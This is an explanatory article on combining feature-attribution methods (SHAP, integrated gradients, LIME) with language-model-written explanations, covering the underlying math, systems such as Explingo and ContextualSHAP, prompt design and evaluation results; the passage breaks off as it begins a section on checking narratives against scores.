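# Grounding language-model explanations in feature attributions such as SHAP and integrated gradients

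## Feature attributions, generated explanations and the case for combining them

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature, such as a table column, a word or a pixel, contributed to it. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are the best-known examples. Large language models can instead explain an output in ordinary prose, which almost anyone can read but which may have little to do with what the explained model did. Since about 2023, researchers have been trying to combine the two. This work belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make model outputs understandable to people. A generated explanation is grounded if attribution scores helped to produce it, check it or train the language model that wrote it, and ungrounded otherwise.

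### What an attribution looks like

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME with the example of a classifier that predicts a patient has the flu. LIME explains the prediction to the doctor with a short list of weighted symptoms. Sneezing and headache count towards the flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can compare the list with her medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction.

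In a second example from the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The attribution for one post gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set that its accuracy figure did not reveal.

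A score of this kind always comes from comparing the output when a feature is present with the output when it is absent. Attribution methods differ mainly in what they count as absent. A method's baseline is the reference input or average output against which it measures contributions.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In attribution the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the output when the model has only the features in the subset $S$. The score of feature $i$ is

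$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the marginal effect of feature $i$, the change in output when $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The score is therefore the average marginal effect of $i$ over all orderings of the features.

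For example, a model with two features, A and B, might output 50 with neither, 60 with A alone, 54 with B alone and 70 with both. The features can be added in only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 − 50 = 10 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| B, then A | 70 − 54 = 16 | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

Alone, feature A adds 10 points and feature B adds 4, but together they add 20, from 50 to 70. The formula splits the extra 6 points evenly, so A scores 13 and B scores 7.

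Most trained models need a value for every feature, so they have no output for "A alone". In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) therefore defined $v(S)$ for SHAP as the model's expected output given the known values of the features in $S$. When no features are known, $v(S)$ is the model's average output, called the base value. The SHAP scores add up to the difference between the base value and the actual prediction. In the simplest case, a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value, $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$.

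Lundberg and Lee proved a uniqueness theorem for methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. Only the Shapley values combine three properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the scores add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input scores zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's marginal effect rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, that feature's score does not fall.

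The theorem holds for a fixed $v$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of these methods, points out that the theorem does not specify which $v$ to use and that the choice affects the scores. Two analysts who choose different $v$ can both compute correct Shapley values for the same prediction and report different numbers.

Exact computation is also slow, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty features. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed several approximations, including Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the scores at once by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on different subsets. A common shortcut is to treat the features as independent when filling in the missing ones.

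### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients suits neural networks, where software can readily compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly. The gradient at the input alone is a poor measure of the input's contribution, because it can be zero even when the input affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the move from 0 to 2 produced the whole output.

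Their remedy was to add up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ marks a point's position on the line. For $f = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(2,3)$, the points on the line are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3\alpha$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1.5. Multiplying by the change in $x_1$ gives a score of $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. For $x_2$, the gradient is $2\alpha$, its integral is 1, and the score is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The two scores sum to 6, the difference between $f(2,3)$ and $f(0,0)$.

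Integrated gradients scores always sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline input. This property is called completeness and is the counterpart of local accuracy in SHAP. The user chooses the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a black image for vision models and an embedding of zeros for text models (an embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a word inside the network). The computation takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

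The Shapley values for this product, measured from the same baseline, are also 3 and 3, since neither input changes the output alone. But the two methods can disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed using $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley method gives each input one half. Both sets of scores add up to the total change, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either method is "somewhat subjective".

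### LIME and erasure

LIME approximates the original model $f$ with a simple model $g$ in the neighbourhood of a single input. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text, and records the output of $f$ on each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original input, and uses the coefficients as the scores. Formally, LIME seeks the $g$ that minimises $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ is the error of $g$ in imitating $f$, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of words in the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular weighting makes this procedure return Shapley values. LIME usually uses a different weighting, chosen by rule of thumb, and its scores may not add up to the prediction.

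The most direct approach is erasure, which means removing or masking a feature and measuring how the output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored each word by the relative change in the log-probability that a network gave to the correct label when the word was removed. Some scores were negative, meaning the network gave the correct label a higher probability without the word. One such word was "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

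Erasure scores need not add up to the gap between the full and baseline outputs. In the two-feature case above, erasing A from the full input lowers the output from 70 to 54, a score of 16, and erasing B lowers it to 60, a score of 10. The scores total 26, while the gap is 20, because both scores include the full joint effect of 6.

### Explaining another model and explaining oneself

The phrase "explanations from language models" can refer to a language model explaining another model's prediction or explaining its own answer. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) makes roughly the same distinction between explanations that typically come from a separate model and the reasoning that a language model writes out for its own answers.

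A narrative is prose that a language model writes about another model's prediction. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts a household's electricity use for the coming week. Its SHAP scores might be +0.23 for last week's usage, −0.15 for the week of the year and +0.08 for the number of holidays. A narrative would explain to the homeowner that high usage last week pushes the forecast up, the season pulls it down, and a holiday raises it slightly. The language model has no access to the forecasting model beyond what the prompt contains. If the prompt contains only the household's data and the forecast, the language model can only guess, from general knowledge, what a sensible forecasting model would rely on. That guess may be good if the forecasting model is sensible, but it would almost certainly have been wrong for the newsgroup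 classifier.

A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own answer. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, list three forms: chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering; token importance, in which it names the words that mattered; and counterfactuals, in which it describes a change to the input that would have altered the answer. Because the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, the explanation could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer, but ordinary training does little to make it do so. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the persuasiveness of self-explanations to training on vast amounts of human text and to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people rate highly. Both push a model towards text that sounds like good human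 reasoning.

Token-importance self-explanations need particular care because they look like attributions. A model that has classified "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative may report that "boring" was the decisive word. It generates that report like any other text, without deleting the word or computing a gradient. The report may well be right, but confirming it would require an attribution method.

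Grounding is also harder for a language model's self-explanation than for a narrative about another model. A narrative often explains a small model that works on a table with a few dozen columns, and SHAP handles such models quickly. Grounding a self-explanation means attributing the language model's own output to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its prompt. The network has billions of parameters, and its owner may keep the weights private. For these reasons, Agarwal and colleagues considered gradient-based assessment of such models nearly impossible. Erasure and LIME require only the model's outputs, but in very large numbers.

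### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity to the scores

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers had been confusing the two, often without naming either. For the newsgroup classifier, an explanation that cited a post's arguments against the existence of God would be plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier relied on the word "Posting". Most readers would find an explanation that cited that word absurd, even though it would be faithful.

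Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Better performance on a task with the explanation in hand does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached its output. Faithfulness matters most where people act on what they believe about the model. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

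Jacovi and Goldberg also urged researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation shorter than the model loses information, so it will always fail on some input. Users need to know whether it is faithful enough for their purpose.

No one has a record of a model's true reasons, so every measure of faithfulness relies on a proxy. One proxy is whether erasing the features that an explanation ranks highest changes the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses another, defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. This ability to predict is called simulatability. The paper compares self-explanations to LIME and SHAP, which also approximate a complicated model with a simple one and judge the simple one by how well it predicts the other's output on nearby inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection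 to measuring user performance does not apply to this proposal, because the observer has to predict the model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

Grounded explanations have a further property, fidelity to the scores, which is how accurately the text reports the attribution scores it was based on. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, fault a narrative if, for instance, it mentions a feature that is not in the SHAP table. They call this property faithfulness, as does much of the literature on narratives, but the same word is also used for whether an explanation reflects how the model made its prediction. A text stating that the time of year lowers the electricity forecast has fidelity to the score of −0.15, but comparing the text with the table cannot show whether the forecasting model relied on the time of year in that way.

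### The argument for grounding

With these terms in place, the case for hybrids is short:

1. Language models write explanations that people can read, but nothing obliges those explanations to match the explained model.
2. Attribution methods compute their scores from the explained model itself, but most people cannot make sense of the scores.
3. If the scores determine the content of the text, the text inherits their connection to the model.
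4. Text tied to attributions should therefore be both readable and faithful.

The first two steps have reasonable support. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which compares the concepts that sway a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention, found explanations that were plausible yet unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is more favourable to self-explanations because they help predict a model's behaviour, but that falls well short of guaranteeing that they are faithful. A homeowner learns very little from an attribution score of "+0.23".

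The third step matters most. The connection has to hold from the model to the attribution scores, from the scores to the text, and from the text to the reader.

The link from model to scores fails when an attribution misrepresents what the model relied on, which can happen even when a method computes its scores from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg note that using highlighted inputs as explanations assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse. In the two-feature example, the scores of 13 and 7 would be the same for a second model in which A always adds 13 and B always adds 7, with no joint effect. Given only the scores, neither a person nor a language model could tell which of the two models produced them.

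When a language model turns attribution scores into text, it may omit a feature, reverse a sign or invent a reason. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) warns that prose can remain coherent while its connection to the attribution evidence weakens, and that language models may present attribution as causation. The narrative form can encourage this last error. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes a narrative as a structured, story-like explanation with cause-and-effect relationships between the features and the decision. SHAP scores, however, concern the model's output and carry no information about causes in the world. They can support the sentence "The model's forecast is higher because last week's usage was high", but not "You will use more electricity because you used more last week".

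The last link fails when a reader misunderstands an accurate text or trusts it too much. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which people relied too heavily on chain-of-thought explanations even when these were wrong. Grounding could make this worse, because readers who know that an explanation is based on a recognised method have one more reason to believe it, even when the method has failed.

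### Who has proposed hybrids, and why

Interest in putting explanations into words is older than today's language models. In *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations*, Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 70 papers from 2006 to 2021 and judged how ready their methods were for natural-language explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) credits Hartmann and colleagues with a 2022 framework for narrative explanations tailored in content and style to the audience.

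Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) presented XAIstories, an early system that uses a large language model, GPT-4, to narrate SHAP scores, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. One of their reasons for using narratives was brevity, since SHAP gives a score to every feature and a model may have dozens or hundreds of features. Explingo, by Zytek and colleagues (2024), uses one language model to write the narrative and another to grade it.

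These proposals take the scores as given and use a language model to explain them because they are hard to read. Work on self-explanations starts with text that already reads well, and researchers add attributions because they doubt that it is true. Agarwal and colleagues called for new methods to make self-explanations more faithful, and *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares hybrid methods with plain self-explanations on the task of deciding whether two records refer to the same thing. The two lines of work therefore need different evidence. Narratives must be easier to understand than the scores without distorting them, while grounded self-explanations must be more faithful than what the model would have written without the attributions.

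General surveys have been slow to treat the combination as a separate subject. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025), in *LLMs for Explainable AI*, divide the field into post-hoc explanations (where they place SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients), intrinsic interpretability (chain-of-thought reasoning) and human-centred explanations (including narratives). They value language models for turning complex outputs into accounts that non-specialists can follow, but warn that an account can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model may recognise a cat by its texture while the explanation attributes the decision to whiskers and a tail. They come closest to grounding when they suggest, as future work, pairing a language model's text with a heatmap from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image behind a classification. In their example, the heatmap marks part of an X-ray and the text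 describes the marked region as showing signs of pneumonia. This pairing is weaker than grounding, because a language model could write the same sentence about almost any chest X-ray with a highlighted patch.

Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models*, address the combination directly, in what they describe as the first systematic review of it. They restrict the review to systems in which language models serve as "post-hoc narrative translators rather than autonomous explainers". Two members of the same research group state the task as a formula. In Giorgi and Silvestri (2025), in *eXplainable AI Narratives*, a technical explanation $e_{tech} = g(f, x)$ comes from applying an attribution method or similar tool $g$ to the model $f$ and the input $x$. The narrative is then

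$$\varepsilon = h(p, x, e_{tech})$$

where $h$ is the language model and $p$ the prompt. The explained model $f$ appears only inside $e_{tech}$. Take the technical explanation away, and the narrative depends on the prompt and the input alone, so anything specific to the model would have to come in through the prompt.

According to He and Martens, the review by Silvestri and colleagues identifies three main dimensions for judging narratives: faithfulness to the explainer, linguistic quality, and usefulness to people. None of the three covers whether the explainer's scores are faithful to the model. He and Martens acknowledge that measuring a narrative against its SHAP table assumes that the table is fully faithful to the model.

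## How attribution scores are turned into a written explanation

The most common hybrid has two separate steps. The attribution method first scores the features behind one prediction of a model (the predictor). The language model then writes a paragraph from a prompt that contains those scores.

### From prediction to prompt

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a predictor and run it on the case that needs an explanation.
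2. Compute attribution scores for that case, usually with SHAP.
3. Sort the features by the absolute size of their scores and keep the first few.
4. Write a prompt with the name, value and score of each of those features, some background, and rules about content and style.
5. Have a language model generate the text.

Sorting features by the absolute size of their scores keeps strong influences in both directions. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* keeps the top three features and allows 250 words for the explanation, while He and Martens keep the top four and allow ten sentences.

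The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* has five parts: a description of the data and what the predictor estimates, an explanation of what SHAP values mean, the applicant's profile, the three features with the largest scores, and the instructions for the narrative. The profile also gives the average or distribution of each feature among approved applicants, so the narrative can compare the applicant with them. For example, one narrative explains that the 48 months a loan applicant requested is far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants.

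He and Martens use a similar table. They ask for a text that opens with the prediction, explains the four features and ends with a summary. They also choose a long prompt that explains SHAP and the task in detail, because earlier research had found that it consistently outperformed a short one.

### A worked example

The following example takes three scores from the household energy illustration of Lukassen and colleagues and adds invented values and units. The predictor forecasts weekly electricity use in hundreds of kilowatt-hours (kWh). Its average forecast is 1.80, or 180 kWh. The three scores sum to +0.16, so the forecast for next week is 1.96, or 196 kWh.

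| Feature | Value | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's use | 215 kWh | 180 kWh | +0.23 |
| Week of the year | 22 (around the end of May) | not meaningful | −0.15 |
| Public holidays in the week | 1 | 0.2 | +0.08 |

Apart from the table, the prompt needs roughly this content:

> Explain to a homeowner with no statistical training why a model forecasts 196 kWh of electricity use for next week. The model's average forecast is 180 kWh. A feature with a positive score raises the forecast, and one with a negative score lowers it. A score of 0.01 equals 1 kWh. Begin with the forecast. Cover the features in order of score size. Give only reasons that are in the table. Use at most 60 words.

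A correct narrative would be:

> The model forecasts that your household will use 196 kWh next week, compared with its average forecast of 180 kWh. Last week's high use of 215 kWh raises the forecast by 23 kWh, the time of year lowers it by 15 kWh, and the public holiday raises it by 8 kWh.

Every number in this text comes from the prompt. Without the line about units, the language model might report a rise of 0.23 kWh, or of 23%. Without the average forecast, the reader would not know what the three effects add to or subtract from.

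The rule against outside reasons excludes claims such as that mild weather reduces heating in May, or that a holiday keeps the family at home. The predictor has no data on the weather or on who is at home, so a language model would be drawing these plausible reasons from general knowledge. If the holiday had scored −0.08 instead, the language model could just as easily have written the opposite, that the family is probably away.

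Some researchers would find this narrative too plain. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) distinguish a description, which lists features and their contributions, from a narrative, which connects them to explain why the model made the prediction. Under their rules, a narrative should have a beginning, middle and end, state cause-and-effect mechanisms explicitly, and use fluent phrasing and a varied vocabulary.

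Cedro and Martens illustrate the difference with a favourable credit prediction. Their description lists each feature's contribution, such as +0.13 for the requested amount and −0.12 for the applicant's age. In their narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the amount, the age of 22 then acts as a counterweight, and the applicant's status as a renter softens the concern further. The narrative is more pleasant to read, but its sequence is invented. SHAP averages over all orderings of the features, so its scores don't show which feature the model used first.

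### Explingo

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues at MIT (2024) let users demonstrate the style they want instead of setting general rules for it. Their system has a Narrator that writes the text and a Grader that scores it, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The Narrator's prompt lists each feature as a triple of name, value and SHAP contribution. For one house, the living area of 2,090 square feet contributes 16,382.07 and the second floor of 983 square feet contributes 16,216.99. One line of the prompt gives the order of the items in each triple, and another says that the model predicts house prices, which indicates that the contributions are in dollars. In the resulting narrative, the living space adds about 16,400 dollars to the predicted price and the second floor adds about 16,200. Because the format is described on its own line, a developer can substitute another kind of explanation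 without redesigning the prompt.

A user sets the style by writing about three to five example narratives for the application. In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Zytek says users find this easier than defining the type of explanation they want.

The Grader scores each narrative on four criteria. For the first three, it uses GPT-4o to grade the narrative five times and averages the results. It calculates the fourth with a formula.

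| Criterion | What earns a high grade | Scale | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All stated values, contributions and directions are correct | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Completeness | Every feature appears with its value and direction | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Fluency | The style matches the user's example narratives | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness | The text is short for its number of features | 0 to 4 | 1 |

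After weighting, each criterion contributes up to 4 points to a total of 16. For a narrative of $L$ words about $F$ features, with a limit of $L_{max}$ words per feature, the conciseness grade is

$$\begin{cases} 4 & \text{if } L \le F L_{max} \\ 4\left(2 - \dfrac{L}{F L_{max}}\right) & \text{if } F L_{max} < L < 2F L_{max} \\ 0 & \text{if } L \ge 2F L_{max} \end{cases}$$

The energy narrative above has 56 words for three features. With a limit of 15 words per feature, its conciseness grade would be $4 \times (2 - 56/45)$, or about 3.0. The narrative would get full marks for accuracy but only 1 out of 2 for completeness, because it mentions "the time of year" without giving the value, week 22. Adding the week number would improve the completeness grade but make the sentence more awkward for a homeowner.

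Zytek and colleagues checked the Grader against human labels on 50 explanation-narrative pairs for accuracy and another 50 for completeness. It agreed with the labels 96% of the time for each. But they had adjusted the Grader's prompts on these same pairs until agreement reached at least 95%, so it may agree less often on new narratives.

For the main experiment, the researchers built nine sets of examples from four public data sets, which cover house prices, students' results, poisonous mushrooms and malware in PDF files. Sets from the same source differ in writing style. They ran 169 explanations through 13 versions of the prompt to produce 2,197 narratives. Each narrative cost 0.38 US cents to write and grade. The table gives the weighted grades for five of the prompt versions.

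| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.32 |
| 1 hand-written | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 | 14.17 |
| 5 hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.71 |
| 1 hand-written, 3 generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.03 |
| 5 hand-written, 5 generated | 3.38 | 3.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 | 14.69 |

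Without examples, GPT-4o produced narratives that the Grader always marked as accurate and complete, but they were long and did not match the desired style. A single hand-written example largely fixed the style and length, but the share of narratives marked accurate fell from 100% to 82% (an average score of 4.00 to 3.29). Zytek likewise said in MIT News that the more guidelines the team added to control style, the more likely the language model was to introduce errors.

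A program wrote additional narratives and kept only those that the Grader scored as perfect for accuracy, completeness and fluency. Using these as examples appears to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the method has a built-in advantage because the same Grader also scored the final narratives.

It is also unclear how much accuracy the narratives lost, because some of the apparent errors were the Grader's. For the two best versions of the prompt, one of the PDF sets scored 0 for accuracy and one of the mushroom sets scored 1.76. The PDF examples used phrases such as "the larger file size". Zytek and colleagues suspect that the Grader marked such narratives as wrong because it had no averages against which to check "larger". In a mushroom case, the Grader rejected a narrative that correctly reported both scores.

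A simple average of the best versions' accuracy scores over the nine sets is about 3.2, well below the 3.80 in the overall results, and the paper does not explain the difference. The advantage of generated examples is therefore less certain than the overall results suggest.

A small test with another model gives clearer evidence that style and fidelity to the scores are separate skills. Mistral-7B, a much smaller language model, scored 3.91 for fluency and 3.81 for conciseness but only 0.98 for accuracy and 1.64 for completeness. It imitated the examples well but often misread the explanation it was given, and someone judging the narratives only by their style would have missed these errors.

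Zytek and colleagues suggest showing users the ordinary SHAP chart whenever a narrative gets too low a score from the Grader. Other researchers have replaced such judgements with automatic checks of each feature's rank, sign and value.

### Putting word scores into sentences

For a text classifier, the words' attribution scores form a saliency map, which researchers usually display as a heatmap over the text. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of putting such maps into sentences. One fills fixed templates with the highest-scoring words or phrases. The other asks OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to explain the prediction from the scores.

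One study used integrated gradients to explain BERT, a language model trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative and news articles by topic. The researchers put each score directly after its word in the prompt, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31)". GPT-3.5 more often matched words with the wrong scores when the two were given as separate lists. The researchers also explained in the prompt that the scores were calculated after the prediction, so the classifier could not have used them.

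Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read the original texts with different kinds of explanation and tried to guess the classifier's output. They preferred GPT-3.5's explanations, which for film reviews averaged 5.88 on a seven-point scale for ease of understanding, against 4.67 for the templates. Participants guessed correctly for 94% of film reviews with GPT-3.5's text and 87.5% with templates, but for news articles they did slightly worse with GPT-3.5's text (78%) than with templates (79.5%).

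Feldhus and colleagues then trained another language model, T5, to predict the classifier's output from the explanation alone. Given the template explanations, T5 was right 94% of the time for film reviews and 92% for news. Its accuracy fell to 81% and 69% with GPT-3.5's explanations, which people liked best.

Some of the errors arose because "negative" has two meanings in sentiment analysis. A negative score means that a word counts against the predicted label, but when the label was "negative sentiment", GPT-3.5 sometimes treated negative scores as support for it. It interpreted them correctly in only 72.5% of the film reviews, but always did so for news topics, where the labels don't have this ambiguity. In one case it also changed a reviewer's "good premise" to "bad premise". Templates cannot make this kind of mistake because they copy the words, but they are repetitive and leave out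 context that readers found useful.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) limits the language model's task further. The software runs eight attribution methods on a text classifier and has Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, put the scores into words. To avoid unfaithful explanations, it does not ask Llama for its own explanation of the classifier's decision. In one example, the classifier mislabeled the review "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". Llama's own explanation might describe how a person would understand the joke, but the user needs to know which words misled the classifier.

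This restriction removes the request for an independent explanation but does not prevent misreadings such as GPT-3.5's. There is also no evidence yet on how well it works for users. The 20 people Dhaini and colleagues surveyed gave the software good ratings, but that was before the team added the language model.

### Adding background and interactions

Other researchers have put more information into the prompt. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) extends the standard SHAP software with five optional settings: readable feature names, feature descriptions, background on the predictor's purpose, the output language, and whether the reader is an expert. The prompt contains a table of scores and an image of the SHAP chart. For energy systems, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) passes structured data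 instead of charts.

In early tests of ContextualSHAP, the language model sometimes confused $E[f(X)]$, the chart's symbol for the average output, with $f(x)$, the symbol for the prediction in the current case. Dwiyanti and colleagues therefore added a fixed passage to the prompt that defines both symbols and describes the result as a statistical prediction that does not replace a diagnosis.

Seven people evaluated the software's explanations of a liver disease predictor, rating how well they felt they understood them on a scale from 1 to 5. The five laypeople gave the chart alone an average of 1.55, the chart with a basic generated text 2.64, and the version with added context 3.28. The two doctors gave averages of 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, and said they preferred concise explanations. The survey was small, so it can only suggest that context helps, and it measured perceived rather than actual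 understanding.

The sample output also shows a risk of supplying context. One patient had a high level of GGT, a liver enzyme, with an attribution score of +0.20. The narrative reports this correctly and then adds that the cause may be alcohol use. The predictor's data include only laboratory results and basic facts about the patient, with nothing about drinking. A reader could easily conclude that the predictor had detected an alcohol problem.

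*Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains to network engineers the forecasts of an optical connection's bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that arrive wrong. Its prompt adds information about the predictor itself, including SHAP interaction values, which measure how far the joint effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects.

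In the earlier example, features A and B had ordinary scores of 13 and 7. Interaction values would be 10 for A, 4 for B and 6 for the pair, making the joint effect visible. Rezaei and colleagues instruct the language model to consult these values when a feature's effect contradicts what an engineer would expect, and revise its conclusion accordingly.

Two experts assessed explanations of 40 predictions without knowing which prompt had produced them. The baseline was a simple prompt that contained only the ordinary SHAP scores. Both prompts used the same language model, a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1.

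| Measure | Simple prompt | Prompt with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct account of the scores | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Scope: covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness, from 0 to 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Rezaei and colleagues report these results as gains of 12.2% in usefulness and 6.2% in scope, with 97.5% correctness. The 12.2% is the 0.61-point difference as a share of the five-point scale. Correctness changed by only 1.2 percentage points, which amounts to one judgement out of 80. Besides the interaction values, the new prompt differed from the simple one by assigning the language model a role, explaining positive and negative scores, and specifying the structure of the answer. Any of these differences could have produced the improvement.

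In one sample explanation from the simple prompt, a score of −0.0033 for the number of spans, or sections of fibre, was wrongly interpreted to mean that more spans would reduce the error rate. The score was negative because the connection had few spans, which lowered the predicted error rate. The improved prompt produced the correct interpretation, but also advice to reduce the number of spans further and to lower another setting, the modulation order, from 64 towards 16. The scores do not show what the predictor would output after those changes, although an engineer could find out by running it on the altered connection.

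### Where the reasons come from

In all of these systems, the language model can report what the prompt contains, such as the size and direction of a score or how a value compares with the average. It is given the scores but not the predictor, so any further reason it gives comes from general knowledge.

A language model's general knowledge can override the scores. For one data set used in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, a predictor estimates which employees are likely to leave their company. Having one to five years of work experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. In 37 of 39 narratives, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, presented this as counting against the employee, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The paper calls such statements plausible falsehoods. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic, presented 3% of favourable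 features as reasons for an unfavourable decision, while the smaller models did so with 51–59%.

The choice of features can also lead to these errors. Another predictor in the same paper assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted chance of failing was above 10%. For a third of the students, all three features in the prompt counted towards passing, so none of them explained the decision. Two Mistral models then described favourable features as risks, and one narrative referred to past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class. The prompt gave both the predicted probability and the threshold, so the models could have correctly explained that the largest influences favoured the student but the predicted risk was still above 10%.

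*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) opposes any use of narratives for tabular predictions. It argues that language models lose information about magnitude when they process numbers as text, and that they often add correlations from their training instead of relying on the data set. The first objection is too broad when the task is to restate a few scores, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with few errors. The second is harder to answer, because even a more capable language model receives no information about why the predictor weighted a feature as it did.

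Some researchers nevertheless want narratives to give such reasons. As a future extension of Explingo, Zytek and colleagues give the example of a house whose predicted price is higher because it was built in 1930. The narrative could add that older houses in that market sell for more because of their better materials and unique history. Even if that is true of the market, the predictor could equally have learned that older houses stand in more expensive neighbourhoods, and the score for the year of construction would not show which explanation is right. To find out, someone would have to examine the predictor or its training data and check, for example, whether older houses still sell for more than newer ones in the same neighbourhood.

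## Checking the written explanation against the scores

A narrative that reverses the sign of a feature's score reads as smoothly as a correct one, so a reader may not notice the error. Feustel, Rach and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), using 20 short dialogues about loan and diabetes predictions. Each dialogue ended with two answers to a user's question, one from a fixed template and one from an OpenAI model (the paper names both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). Nine AI experts and eleven laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5.

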